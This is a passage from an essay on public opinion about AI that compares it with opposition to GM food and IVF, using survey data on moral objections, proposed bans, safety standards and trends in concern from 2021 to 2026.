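The strongest evidence for comparing AI with GM food is how people talk about it. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found moral language in headlines about AI, and most opponents of its everyday uses answered in absolute terms. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 59% agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, and 64% thought it would become too difficult to say what is human and what is not. The latter concern is close to Simons's line between persons and things. Companies have spent years advertising the benefits of AI, but the public has not become more enthusiastic.

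Absolute opposition to AI as a whole appears to be less common than to GM food. Eom and colleagues asked people whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits. About 27% of the sample agreed, including 7% of the sample who agreed strongly, and 50% disagreed. In the American surveys of GM food, between 46% and 53% of people were absolute opponents. The questions differed, and Eom and colleagues didn't ask people to suppose that the risks were small. Ruth could therefore have agreed, so even 27% may overstate the share of people who hold Daniel's view.

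Moral language is also a poor guide to what people want to prohibit. Since 59% of respondents expected AI to cross forbidden boundaries and 27% thought it wrong to create AI, at least 32% expected AI to cross those boundaries but did not think it wrong to create. They may think some uses of AI are unacceptable and others are fine.

When pollsters offer people safeguards, many give up the demand for a ban. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group. It asked them to choose between pairs of policies on advanced AI:

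| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| No local data centres or data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Data centres with AI rules or no local data centres | 47% | 38% | 15% |

The ban on advanced AI would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. Daniel would prefer even a temporary ban to safety standards, because the standards would let companies carry on. So people like him should be among the 21% who chose the ban, or perhaps the 13% who weren't sure. The 21% would also include people like Ruth who doubted that the standards would work. Support for banning local data centres fell by a third, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative included rules on AI. The respondents came from online panels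 that anyone can join. Roser considers such samples too unreliable to include, but differences between answers within one poll are probably more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Views on medicine show a similar pattern. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI being involved in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Yet Americans were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative work if a human reviewed it. This resembles the compromise Marta offered over criminal sentences. Some people may want a human reviewer to catch mistakes, while others may think patients are owed a human decision.

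The comparison with GM food can also support the opposite of the usual conclusion. When Royzman and colleagues helped opponents imagine GM food that was safe and useful, most accepted it. If opponents of AI are similar, most would accept AI they believed to be safe, and their absolute answers mainly show that they don't believe it is. Experts could reply that existing evidence already showed GM food to be safe, but nobody can say that about superintelligence, so opponents who refuse to be reassured may be judging the evidence correctly.

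### Whether opposition will fade with use

IVF was once scandalous and is now routine, and AI might likewise become more accepted as people get used to it. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI are slightly more accepting of its uses, but people who like AI are also more likely to try it, which may partly explain the finding.

Public opinion has so far moved the other way. Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results.

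| Feeling | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern outweighs excitement | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| The two are equal | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Excitement outweighs concern | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when chatbots were becoming widely known. Concern has hardly changed since, although AI has become far more common. Familiarity could be reducing concern while something else, such as news of job losses or more powerful models, increases it by about as much. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they started using AI.

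McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that young adults are the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves, although they might seem the most likely to get used to a new technology. But in the poll by the AI Policy Institute, only 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Both findings could be right if young people are excited by AI and also expect it to take their jobs.

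Contact with AI at work may even increase opposition. According to The Argument, voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which it describes as the two most exposed to AI. Two industries are too few to establish a pattern, and people have worried about robots in factories for decades.

Whether familiarity reduces opposition should depend on what people object to. Critics' main practical fear about IVF eased when it produced healthy children, and the procedure people got used to was much the same one they had feared. A person who uses a chatbot to plan a budget learns that the chatbot is useful, but learns almost nothing about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Using AI also doesn't give that person a say in how companies develop it. Opposition to AI companions or AI art could therefore fade with use while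 support for a ban on superintelligence stayed the same. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that expecting benefits doesn't prevent concern from growing.

The forecast also depends on nothing going badly wrong in the meantime. The experts put the chance of a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, and gave even odds that, if it happened, it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 31% within a decade. A comparable disaster in the early years of IVF might have kept it from becoming routine.
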